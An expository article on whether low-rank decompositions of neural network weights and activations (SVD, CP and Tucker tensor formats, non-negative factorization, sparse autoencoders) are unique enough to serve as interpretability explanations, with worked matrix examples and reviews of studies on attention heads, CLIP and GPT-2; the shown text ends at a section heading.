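# Uniqueness and identifiability of low-rank decompositions used as explanations of neural networks

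## What is a low-rank explanation of a network, and what would make it identifiable?

A low-rank explanation of a neural network writes some part of the network as a sum of a few simple terms and treats each term as one piece of what the network does. The algebra is old, and engineers also use it to compress networks. Its use for explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Such an explanation is reliable only if the network determines the terms, a property statisticians call identifiability. Suppose a researcher reports that one term handles negation. If the same procedure, started from another random seed, would have produced different terms that fit the network equally well, and none of them handled negation, then the finding reflects the procedure rather than the network.

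### What there is to decompose

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by one or more matrices of weights and usually applies a nonlinear operation too. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The vectors passed between layers, called activations, differ from input to input. Researchers decompose the weights, the activations, and the input-output function, which maps the network's input to its output.

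In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed 24 weight matrices of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. These were all of its weight matrices except the ones that turn words into vectors and back. They wrote each one as a sum of simple matrices, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The procedure allowed up to 38,912 of these simple matrices in total and ended up using about 10,000. The model needs an average of 205 of them at any one position in a text, as estimated by an auxiliary network trained for this purpose.

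Work on activations often uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate each activation vector x by Dz, ignoring a constant offset. The columns of D are fixed directions, called atoms, and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) observe in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that people often interpret single atoms as concepts, such as a topic or a syntactic pattern. If the activation vectors for many inputs form the columns of a matrix, the autoencoder also approximates that matrix by a sum of simple terms, each the product of an atom (a column) and its row of coefficients across those inputs. As in the work of Bushnaq and colleagues, the total number of terms can exceed the number of rows or columns, but only a few are nonzero on any one input, so "low-rank" applies a little loosely to both methods.

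*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) decomposes the input-output function. It derives formulas for the quadratic polynomial that best approximates an ordinary network layer when the inputs are Gaussian, then splits the polynomial's coefficients into eigenvectors for inspection. For a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, quadratic approximations still explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs at the end of training, on synthetic inputs that imitate the images. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) instead writes a prediction as one function for each input variable plus a remainder for interactions among variables. Its terms are curves rather than products of vectors, but the same questions apply to them.

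People also mean different things when they name a term. If they call it a feature, they claim that the network represents some property of the input along that term's direction. Calling it a mechanism is a stronger claim, that the term carries out a separable step of the computation, so removing it changes nothing on inputs where that step plays no part. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defends the word mechanism for components that sum to the original weights, provided the network needs only a few of them on any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists these conditions as faithfulness and minimality, along with simplicity, which means that each component should span few matrices and few ranks. Bushnaq and colleagues, in the same line of work, also require that the unneeded components can be removed in any combination. Yet they claim only that components meeting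 every condition are strong candidates for mechanisms, and only if one accepts that networks other than toy models have such mechanisms at all.

These conditions don't rule out a second set of components that meets them equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating the atoms of a sparse autoencoder as the one true basis of features.

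### Rank-one terms in matrices and tensors

The outer product of two vectors is the matrix of all products of an entry of the first with an entry of the second. For a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 4), the outer product a ⊗ b has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Every row is a multiple of b and every column is a multiple of a, and a nonzero matrix with this property has rank one. Adding the outer product of (0, 1) and (1, 0), which has a single 1 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, gives the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (7, 8). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so no single outer product equals this matrix, and its rank is two.

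The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns, which is also the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Each outer product in such a sum is a rank-one term, and the vectors in it are its factors. These terms are simple in that they take few numbers to write down. A 768 by 3,072 matrix, a size that occurs in the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, has about 2.4 million entries, but if it has rank one, 3,840 numbers are enough to specify it.

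A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. Each index is a mode, and the number of modes is the tensor's order, so a vector has order one and a matrix order two. A 2 × 2 × 2 tensor has eight entries, which can be pictured as two matrices, one behind the other. The outer product of three vectors, a ⊗ b ⊗ c, has the entries aᵢbⱼcₖ. With a and b as before and c = (1, 5), the front matrix has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the back matrix is five times the front one, with rows (15, 20) and (30, 40). The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) points out that many parts of a language model have this kind of shape, for example the weights of several layers stacked together.

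The rank of a tensor is again the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it, and a sum with that many terms is called a CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition. Unlike the rank of a matrix, which cannot exceed its number of rows or columns, the rank of a tensor can exceed its dimensions, as Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) note in their review, *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*. The most important difference for explanation, which they also stress, is that a tensor of order three or more has only one CP decomposition under mild conditions, while matrices have no comparable property.

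### The bilinear layer

One kind of layer turns into a tensor without any approximation. A bilinear layer multiplies its input x by two matrices U and V, multiplies the two resulting vectors entry by entry (the symbol for this is ⊙), and multiplies the outcome by a third matrix W:

y = W(Ux ⊙ Vx)

Each entry of Ux ⊙ Vx is the value of one hidden unit. Write uᵣ and vᵣ for row r of U and of V, and wᵣ for column r of W. Hidden unit r then has the value (uᵣ · x)(vᵣ · x), a product of two weighted sums of the input, and it adds that value times wᵣ to the output. Over all units this gives

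y = Σᵣ wᵣ (uᵣ · x)(vᵣ · x).

Multiplying out the brackets turns output i into yᵢ = Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ xⱼ xₖ, with Tᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ Wᵢᵣ Uᵣⱼ Vᵣₖ. The numbers Tᵢⱼₖ form a tensor with one output mode and two input modes, and by the definition of the outer product

T = Σᵣ wᵣ ⊗ uᵣ ⊗ vᵣ.

Each hidden unit contributes exactly one rank-one term.

For example, a layer might have two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Unit 1 has u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (2, 1), so its value is x₁x₂. Unit 2 has u = (1, 1), v = (1, −1) and w = (0, 1), so its value is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). For x = (3, 1) the values are 3 and 8, and the output is 3·(2, 1) + 8·(0, 1) = (6, 11). The slice of T for output 1 is the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), which is another way to write y₁ = 2x₁x₂.

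*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) set out this tensor form. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied it to trained image classifiers and language models in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They cite earlier results in which bilinear layers outperform ordinary layers in language modelling and come close to SwiGLU, a related layer that competitive models use. They also observe that only the part of T that is symmetric in its two input modes affects the output, because x enters the product twice.

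A bilinear layer's hidden units already give one decomposition of T. If no other sum for T is as short or shorter, a perfect decomposition algorithm will just return the hidden units. That result would be modest but solid, because it would rule out every other list of parts of the same form and length.

### Faithful, unique, and about the network

A decomposition is faithful if it agrees with the network to a stated error, either in the weights or in the outputs on a stated set of inputs. The field uses the term more loosely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), for instance, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "explanatory faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation fits a model. The error and the test need stating because whether a decomposition counts as faithful depends heavily on them. The language model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a prediction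 loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the rank-one matrices in place but without the small correction that makes their sum exact. It is between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the matrices that the method marks as important for each input. The team also used an optimizer to search for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unimportant matrices. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and about 25 after 160, though the team doubts that a good decomposition should withstand every such search.

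A faithful decomposition may not be unique within its class. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a tiny network trained on the logical function XOR and found many different subnetworks that each reproduce its output with zero error. Even a unique decomposition may have terms that don't correspond to anything the network does. The curves of Caicedo and colleagues, for example, are unique only for a given choice of baseline, the value that stands for an absent variable. A different baseline will generally give different curves that are also unique.

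A readable label does not show that a decomposition is identifiable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how sparse autoencoders depend on the random seed, points out that automatic labelling can attach plausible descriptions even in random settings.

### Identifiability and harmless differences

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different probability distributions of the data. If a model is not identifiable, more data will not make it so. For example, if a measurement depends on two unknown numbers only through their sum, a million measurements can give a precise estimate of the sum but cannot determine the two numbers. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability, calling explanations identifiable if exactly one meets a fixed set of validity standards.

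In a decomposition, the terms correspond to the parameters and the object being decomposed corresponds to the distribution. The analyst chooses a class of decompositions, such as all sums of at most R rank-one terms, and states in advance which differences are harmless. A decomposition is then identifiable if every other member of the class that adds up to the same object differs from it only in harmless ways. If the object consists of weights, the analyst has every number, so a failure cannot be due to scarce data. Activations, however, are sampled. Nelson and colleagues therefore call a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data must give the same atoms and coefficients, up to small tolerances, after their order and signs are matched. They treat this as a precondition for anything more ambitious, since runs that disagree cannot all have found the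 true concepts.

Reordering the terms is harmless because it does not change their sum. Factors can also be rescaled within a term, since doubling a and halving b leaves a ⊗ b ⊗ c unchanged. Signs can be flipped in pairs. Replacing both u and v in a hidden unit by −u and −v leaves (u · x)(v · x) unchanged, while flipping only one reverses the sign of the unit's contribution. None of these harmless changes affects which inputs make a term large or what the term adds to the output, but they can distort comparisons between terms that don't account for them. Bushnaq and colleagues measure how strongly an input engages a term by taking the input's product with one factor and multiplying it by the length of the other, because the split of scale between the two is arbitrary.

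Mixing the terms of a decomposition can change the explanation even when the matrix stays the same. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes a two-entry input through unchanged. It equals (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), which suggests that one part of the layer carries x₁ and another carries x₂. It also equals ½ (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) + ½ (1, −1) ⊗ (1, −1), which suggests that one part responds to the sum of the entries and another to their difference. Both decompositions are exact and have two terms, but on the input (1, 1) the x₁ and x₂ terms are both active, while the difference term is zero. Deleting a term also has different effects: removing the x₂ term makes the second output always zero, whereas removing the difference term makes the two outputs always equal. An engineer who wanted to edit the layer would need to know which decomposition is right, and could not determine that from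 the matrix alone.

This rotational freedom exists for every matrix of rank two or more, but it doesn't change the space that the factors span. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, where features that don't reappear under a new seed together span subspaces that do. For tensors of order three, Kruskal's theorem gives conditions under which no such mixing is possible, so the individual terms are also uniquely determined.

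## Why does a weight matrix have infinitely many exact factorizations?

The identity matrix had two exact splits that suggested different parts. Every matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many, and one line of algebra produces them. Suppose X = Σᵣ aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ with R terms. Set the vectors aᵣ side by side as the columns of a factor matrix A, and the vectors bᵣ as the columns of a factor matrix B. The sum is then the matrix product X = ABᵀ. For any invertible R × R matrix M, the product MM⁻¹ is the identity, so it can go in the middle without changing the result:

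X = ABᵀ = A M M⁻¹ Bᵀ = (AM)(BM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

The columns of AM and BM⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹, are the factors of another decomposition with the same number of terms and exactly the same sum. Each new factor is a linear combination of the old ones.

A diagonal M only rescales the factors and a permutation only reorders them, so both are harmless. If R equals the rank of X, any M that isn't a product of these two kinds changes at least some of the terms. M has R² entries, and rescaling accounts for R degrees of freedom, so the alternatives form a family with R² − R dimensions. That is 2 dimensions for a matrix of rank two and 4,032 for a matrix of rank 64.

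With R equal to the rank there are also no other exact factorizations. The columns of A are a basis of the space that the columns of X span, and so are the columns of any competing factor matrix. Two bases of one space always differ by an invertible M, and once M is known the other factor matrix has to be BM⁻ᵀ. (Sums with more terms than the rank have further freedom on top of this.)

### Two exact splits of one matrix

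Let X have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). As a layer, it computes y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂. In a term a ⊗ b, the product b · x sets how strongly the term responds to an input, and a is the direction that the term adds to the output. Taking X one row at a time gives

X = (1, 0) ⊗ (2, 1) + (0, 1) ⊗ (1, 2),

with one term for each output. X also has two eigenvectors, directions that it stretches without turning. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) as it is, so the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The eigenvectors give

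X = 3/2 (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) + 1/2 (1, −1) ⊗ (1, −1),

with one term that responds to the sum of the inputs and one that responds to their difference.

In the row split, X is the sum of a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0) and a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 2). In the eigenvector split, it is the sum of a matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) and a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Both sums equal X exactly, but they have no term in common. The matrix M that converts the first split into the second has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

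Two decompositions can even share a factor and still disagree about it. Another exact split is

X = (1, 0) ⊗ (1, −1) + (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 2).

This factorization, like the row split, has a term that contributes only to the first output, but the term depends on x₁ − x₂ instead of 2x₁ + x₂. Deleting it leaves y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂, whereas deleting the corresponding term in the row split leaves y₁ = 0.

### What every factorization agrees on

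All these factorizations have the same product, and therefore the same rank. They also have the same column space, which is the set of all outputs the matrix can produce, because mixing the columns of A doesn't change what they span. For the same reason, they have the same row space, which is the part of the input space that affects the output.

In the example, this agreement is not very informative, because both spaces are the whole plane. It is much more informative for a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64. Every exact factorization then has the same 64-dimensional column space, so the claim that the layer writes only to that subspace holds for all of them. But a factorization can't show that one direction within the subspace is special, because any nonzero vector in the subspace is a factor in some exact factorization. The direction is unique only for a matrix of rank one, which has no second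 term to combine with the first.

### The singular value decomposition as a convention

The singular value decomposition (SVD) removes most of the freedom by requiring orthogonality. It writes X = Σᵣ σᵣ uᵣ ⊗ vᵣ, where the uᵣ are perpendicular unit vectors, the vᵣ are too, and the singular values σᵣ are positive and listed in decreasing order. The row split of the example fails this requirement because (2, 1) · (1, 2) = 4, not zero. The eigenvector split meets it, with singular values 3 and 1, and is the only split that does, apart from flipping both signs within a term. This is because XXᵀ = Σᵣ σᵣ² uᵣ ⊗ uᵣ, so the uᵣ must be eigenvectors of XXᵀ, and a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all differ has only one set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors, up to sign.

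The layer computes the same outputs whether or not its parts are perpendicular. Even if a designer had built this layer with a separate part for each output, the SVD would still return the sum and the difference.

Engineers also value the SVD because keeping its k largest terms gives the closest matrix of rank k, measured by the squared differences between entries. But this is a property of the truncated sum, whose terms can be rotated in the same way as those of any other matrix of rank k.

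The convention also does not give a single answer when singular values are equal. The identity matrix has singular values 1 and 1, and both of its splits in the previous section are valid SVDs, as is the split along any other pair of perpendicular directions. When singular values are close but not equal, the answer is unique, but a small error in the matrix can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle.

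A less obvious weakness is that right angles depend on the coordinates. Suppose x₁ is a length and its units change from millimetres to centimetres. The number for x₁ becomes ten times smaller, so its weights have to become ten times larger, and the matrix now has the rows (20, 1) and (10, 2). The layer still computes the same outputs from the same physical inputs, but the singular values change from 3 and 1 to about 22.4 and 1.34, and the first output direction moves from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, 0.45).

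Converting the new terms back to millimetres makes them comparable with the old ones. The first term then has rows (2.00, 1.60) and (1.01, 0.81), and the second has rows (0.00, −0.60) and (−0.01, 1.19). They add up to the original X, so they are another exact split. The second term responded to the difference of the two inputs before the change of units, but now it responds almost only to x₂. The change of units doesn't affect the row split in this way. Its first term becomes (1, 0) ⊗ (20, 1), which is the same function of the same input.

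The scale of the inputs to a layer inside a network is often as arbitrary as a choice of physical units. Many transformer language models multiply each entry of a vector by a learned number just before applying a weight matrix. An analyst can keep these numbers separate or multiply them into the matrix. Multiplying them in leaves the network's function unchanged but usually changes the matrix's singular vectors.

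### Rotation in factor analysis

Psychologists encountered rotational freedom in the first half of the twentieth century through factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many test scores by a few hidden abilities. Its main result is a table L of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each ability. If the abilities are uncorrelated, the model predicts that the covariances between the tests are the off-diagonal entries of LLᵀ. For any rotation Q, (LQ)(LQ)ᵀ = LLᵀ, so L and LQ fit any test data equally well.

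Louis Thurstone addressed this problem in the 1930s and 1940s by rotating the table until each test loaded on only a few abilities, a pattern he called simple structure. At first this took drawings and judgement. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, a formula for choosing the rotation mechanically. For each ability, varimax computes the variance of the squared loadings across all the tests, and it chooses the rotation that maximizes the sum of these variances.

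The matrix X can also be read as the covariances of two tests, ignoring the variance specific to each test. The eigenvectors give both tests a loading of 1.22 on the first ability, and loadings of 0.71 and −0.71 on the second, which looks like a general ability plus a contrast. The squared loadings within each column are equal, so the varimax criterion is zero, its minimum. Rotating the loadings by 45 degrees maximizes the criterion. The tests then load 1.37 and 0.37 on one ability and 0.37 and 1.37 on the other, which looks like two abilities with a test for each. Both sets of loadings reproduce the covariances exactly.

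Thurstone used rotation to argue for several primary mental abilities, against Charles Spearman's single general intelligence. With Kaiser's formula, two analysts with the same data would choose the same rotation and get the same table. But the table describes real abilities only if those abilities have simple structure, and the covariances can't show whether they do. Stronger assumptions, such as non-negativity, independence and sparsity, can narrow the choice further.

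### Mixing inside an attention head

Transformers contain matrices that are already stored in factored form. An attention head moves information between positions in a text. For each position i it multiplies the vector xᵢ there by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and by a matrix W_K to get a key. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers often use, xᵢ has 768 entries, while queries and keys have 64. How strongly position i draws on position j depends on the dot product of the query at i and the key at j. With xᵢ and xⱼ as rows, and leaving out constant offsets, that score is

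(xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) = xᵢ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) xⱼᵀ.

The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64. Replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K M⁻ᵀ, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, therefore leaves every score unchanged. Similarly, once the scores are fixed, what the head copies depends only on the product of the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes both freedoms, along with the more obvious freedom to reorder the heads. The seventeenth column of W_Q, for example, has no definite function of its own, because another network with the same behaviour can have almost any other vector from the column space of W_Q in its place.

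Quantities that depend on the factors separately can change with the choice of factorization. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest case, multiplying a head's query weights by a positive number and dividing its key weights by the same number. This leaves the attention scores unchanged but scales the gradients for the two matrices in opposite directions, so it can change a ranking of heads by gradient size.

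Ordinary layers have far less of this freedom because they apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately between the two matrices, and mixing units before that function generally changes the output. For the SwiGLU layers of Llama-style models, *Same Function, Different Gradients* lists only one rescaling per hidden unit, which is harmless.

Rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use, narrows the range of query and key matrices that produce the same attention scores. It groups the entries of queries and keys into pairs, treats each pair as a vector in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to its position in the text, at a different speed in each plane. The score for two positions at distance Δ then depends on W_Q R(Δ) W_Kᵀ, where R(Δ) combines these rotations. A mixing matrix M leaves the scores unchanged only if M R(Δ) M⁻¹ = R(Δ) at every distance.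 This rules out mixing between planes, because they rotate at different speeds. Within a plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with a rotation are rotations, rescalings, and combinations of the two. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) states that the remaining freedom is one rotation and one positive rescaling per plane. For a head with 64 query entries, this reduces the freedom from 4,096 dimensions to 64.

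So the network's behaviour determines each plane's contribution to the score, a matrix of rank at most two, but leaves the two directions inside the plane arbitrary. The value and output matrices are no more constrained than before, because the rotations don't act on them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that this leaves only one free rotation per group instead of one per head.

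One response to this freedom is to compute only quantities that are the same for every exact factorization. Bento measures how much a head's combined query-key matrix changes with distance, relative to its size at distance zero. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this measure has a correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly a head acts as an induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all fall within the lowest 7 to 30 percent of heads on this measure, depending on the model.

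Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare heads by the 64-dimensional subspaces that their weights span. Their measure sums the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, so it runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. In GPT-2 Small it recovers connections known from earlier work, such as the one from head 10 in layer 8 to head 6 in layer 9. They compare it with an older score that uses the full matrix products and so counts directions with large singular values more heavily. The two agree well over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure. They also find that the older score changes substantially when the weights are preprocessed in ways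 meant only to simplify them.

Both measures are unaffected by the arbitrary choice of M within a head, but they use lengths or angles, so a change of units like the one in the example would alter them.

### Tensor formats with the same freedom

Going from matrices to tensors doesn't remove rotational freedom by itself. It depends on the format. The Tucker decomposition of a three-way tensor is

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σ G_pqr U_ip V_jq W_kr, summed over p, q and r,

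with a factor matrix for each mode and a small core tensor G that says how strongly each combination of columns contributes. Replace U by UM, multiply the first mode of G by M⁻¹, and T stays the same. The other two modes allow the same move. A tensor train writes a tensor as a chain of small arrays, each joined to the next by a sum over a shared index, and an M and its inverse fit into every joint.

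CP decomposition is the special case of Tucker in which G is diagonal, so column r of U combines only with column r of V and column r of W. Most choices of M would make G non-diagonal, which is why a CP decomposition can be unique. Borsoi and colleagues list Tucker, tensor trains and the related hierarchical Tucker format as not unique. They also note that these formats have efficient and stable algorithms, while computing a CP decomposition is hard in general. This makes the non-unique formats a good choice for compression, where any of the equivalent cores will do, but their non-uniqueness matters when someone assigns a meaning to a column of U.

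### Studies that read singular vectors as concepts

Several studies nevertheless attach meanings to individual singular vectors. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes an early example from 2022, in which Beren Millidge and Sid Black matched the singular vectors of value-output products in language models with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. The output-side vectors tended to have readable meanings, and in some heads most of them concerned a single topic. The shared topic suggests that the individual vectors are not special, because if nearly all of a head's output-side singular vectors relate to one topic, other directions in that space probably do too.

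The more recent studies decompose the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O instead of the stored factors, so the arbitrary M inside a head doesn't affect their results. It is still an open question whether the singular vectors of a product are the right parts to split it into.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) examined a version of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space. They took 64 singular vectors from the value-output product of each of the 16 heads in each of the last four layers of the image part, 4,096 vectors in total. An algorithm described each vector as a weighted combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 1.35 million concepts. It described one vector with "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar phrases, and another with phrases about pairs, such as "two girls" and "comedy duos". These labels are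 a little less impressive than they look, because the algorithm favours concepts that resemble those it has already chosen. They also replaced the last layer's vectors with their reconstructions from concepts, which barely reduced the model's accuracy on several image classification tasks.

Their strongest evidence comes from an editing experiment. The Waterbirds test shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, so a classifier that relies on the background fails. A language model rated how closely each vector's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, and the team set the singular values of the high-scoring vectors to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5 to 82.7 percent overall, and from 47.9 to 70.6 percent on the worst group of images. Removing the same number of vectors at random lowered overall accuracy to 72.0 percent and worst-group accuracy to 45.1 percent.

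So the labels carry information about what the weights do. But setting some of a head's singular values to zero removes the part of the head's output that lies in the subspace spanned by the corresponding output vectors, and any other basis of that subspace would define the same edit. An earlier method that removes whole heads already reached 81.8 and 68.0 percent, so most of the gain doesn't require individual vectors. The random controls of Gentile and colleagues remove other singular vectors, so they don't test whether singular vectors work better than another set of perpendicular directions in the same space.

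A second experiment does treat the vectors one by one, multiplying each singular value by a factor that depends on how closely the vector's concepts match a classification task. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 77.5 percent on flowers, from 36.6 to 36.9 on aircraft and from 50.1 to 50.9 on textures, while random factors lowered it slightly. These gains are small, and the experiment again makes comparisons only among the singular vectors.

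In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) computed the SVD of each matrix in both the attention and the ordinary layers of GPT-2 Small. They gave every singular direction a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. The three tasks were to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", to give an end year later than a start year, and to choose between "he" and "she".

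| Task | Singular directions removed | Divergence from the original predictions | Exact match | Accuracy, pruned and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Years | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not applicable |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 and 0.77 |

A small share of the directions is thus enough to imitate the model fairly well on narrow tasks. The imitation is worse on the task involving years, where many answers are correct and the pruned model often gives a different one from the original. The learned masks did much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection. Both alternatives also use singular directions, so we can't tell from these results whether a rotated basis would have allowed equally heavy pruning.

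Ahmad and colleagues then assigned roles to single directions. In head 6 of layer 9, the first direction responds to the start of the text. The seventh separates names from actions, with average scores of +3.52 and −4.44, and the 28th marks names in general. In other heads the roles overlap. In head 1 of layer 9, six directions each scored the digits of the start year highest in 73 to 100 percent of prompts. One of the six did so in 91 percent, yet its mask was practically zero. Directions that share a role could be mixed without much change to the description.

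Their interventions on pronouns test causation more directly. For the directions linked to gender, the team replaced the activation on each prompt with its average on prompts of the other gender. At natural strength, this changed 83.5 percent of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7 percent of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the singular values raised these figures to 100 and 67 percent, and with a factor of five, both were 100 percent. These directions clearly influence the pronoun, but the complete reversal that the paper stresses requires activity well beyond what the model normally produces.

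The swap has the same limitation as the edit to CLIP. Two of the gender directions belong to head 9 of layer 10, and both are most associated with the words "her" and "she". The effect of swapping both together depends only on the plane they span, so any other pair of perpendicular directions in that plane would give exactly the same result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the head writes gender information into this plane, but not that the two vectors have separate roles.

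Both studies also make choices of scale. Gentile and colleagues multiply the learned scaling factors into the weights before the SVD, sensibly arguing that the head then reads directly from the vectors that pass between layers. Ahmad and colleagues handle constant offsets by adding an input that always equals 1. If they had used 10 instead and divided the offsets by 10, the network would have computed the same thing, but the singular vectors would generally have been different, as in the example with millimetres and centimetres.

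On this evidence, some small subspaces of attention heads carry specific information that researchers can remove or exchange. Neither study shows that the singular vectors are better parts than other directions in the same subspaces. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the link between singular directions and subroutines "lacks formal justification". A more informative test would be to rotate the vectors within each head at random, then repeat the labelling, masking and edits with the rotated vectors. If the singular vectors gave clearly sparser masks or more selective edits than the rotated ones, that would be a reason to prefer them, which orthogonality alone doesn't provide.

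## Can non-negativity, independence or sparsity fix the factors of a matrix?

Orthogonality picks one factorization by convention, regardless of the network. Non-negativity, independence and sparsity are assumptions about the parts, so they can be true or false. If such an assumption is true and strong enough, it allows only harmless mixing matrices M, which reorder or rescale the factors. Researchers mostly apply these assumptions to activations. Each column of X is then the activation vector for one input, each column of A is a direction that might represent a concept, and each row of B lists how much of each concept one input contains.

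### Non-negative factors

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of A and B to be zero or positive, so terms can add up but never cancel. This excludes the eigenvector split of the example matrix X with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), because (1, −1) has a negative entry. It doesn't exclude the row split, which is X = IX, where I is the identity matrix. Nor does it exclude X = XI, which has one term for each input instead of one for each output:

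XI = (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, 2) ⊗ (0, 1).

No reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

X has infinitely many other non-negative factorizations. If its columns, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are drawn as arrows in the plane, a non-negative factorization needs two arrows a₁ and a₂, without negative entries, such that both columns lie in the wedge between them. The arrow a₁ can point anywhere between the horizontal axis and (2, 1), a range of about 27 degrees, and a₂ can point anywhere in the equally wide range between (1, 2) and the vertical axis. For example, a₁ = (3, 1) and a₂ = (1, 3) work, since (2, 1) is 5/8 of a₁ plus 1/8 of a₂, and (1, 2) is 1/8 of a₁ plus 5/8 of a₂. In contrast, the columns of the diagonal matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) lie on the two axes, so a₁ and a₂ must lie there too, and the factorization is unique up to order and scale.

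*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reviews the conditions that remove this room when there are R terms. The best known is separability of B, which means that for each concept, at least one input contains only that concept. In a satellite image, such an input would be a pixel that shows a single material. The columns of A then appear among the columns of X, apart from scale, and simple algorithms can find them. But separability of B alone doesn't make a non-negative factorization unique. For example, X can be factored exactly as XI, where B is the identity and therefore separable, but also as IX. The first uniqueness theorem, from 2004, therefore adds the condition that every column of A must contain a zero, in a different row for each column.

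Many data sets have no pure inputs, and a weaker condition called "sufficiently scattered" covers some of them. Take the rows of B as arrows and consider all their non-negative combinations. These must include the whole round cone of vectors x with

x₁ + … + x_R ≥ √(R − 1) ‖x‖,

which is the cone around the diagonal that just touches every wall of the non-negative region. They must also not fit inside any rotated copy of that region. If both A and B are sufficiently scattered, every exact non-negative factorization with R terms is the same up to order and scale.

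The condition is no weaker than separability with two terms, because the round cone then fills the whole quadrant, but it is weaker with three. Suppose six inputs each mix two of three concepts in the ratio 3 to 1, with one input for each choice of main and minor concept. No input is pure, so separability fails, but B is sufficiently scattered. At a ratio of 2 to 1, the condition just fails, because the combinations then also fit inside a rotated copy of the non-negative region.

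Checking the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Fu and colleagues report, as a rule of thumb from experiments with random matrices, that the condition nearly always holds if every column of the factor matrix has at least R − 1 zeros. If either A or B has no zeros, the factorization isn't unique.

This is a serious restriction when the true directions have no zeros. One remedy is to drop the constraint on A, require the rows of B to be non-negative and add up to one, and choose the A whose columns enclose the smallest volume. If B is sufficiently scattered and A has full rank, the answer is unique. For the example matrix, this criterion returns XI, but applying it to the transpose of X and transposing the result back gives IX. The criterion can therefore decide between the two factorizations only if the analyst already knows which factor the assumption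 describes.

### Concepts from image networks

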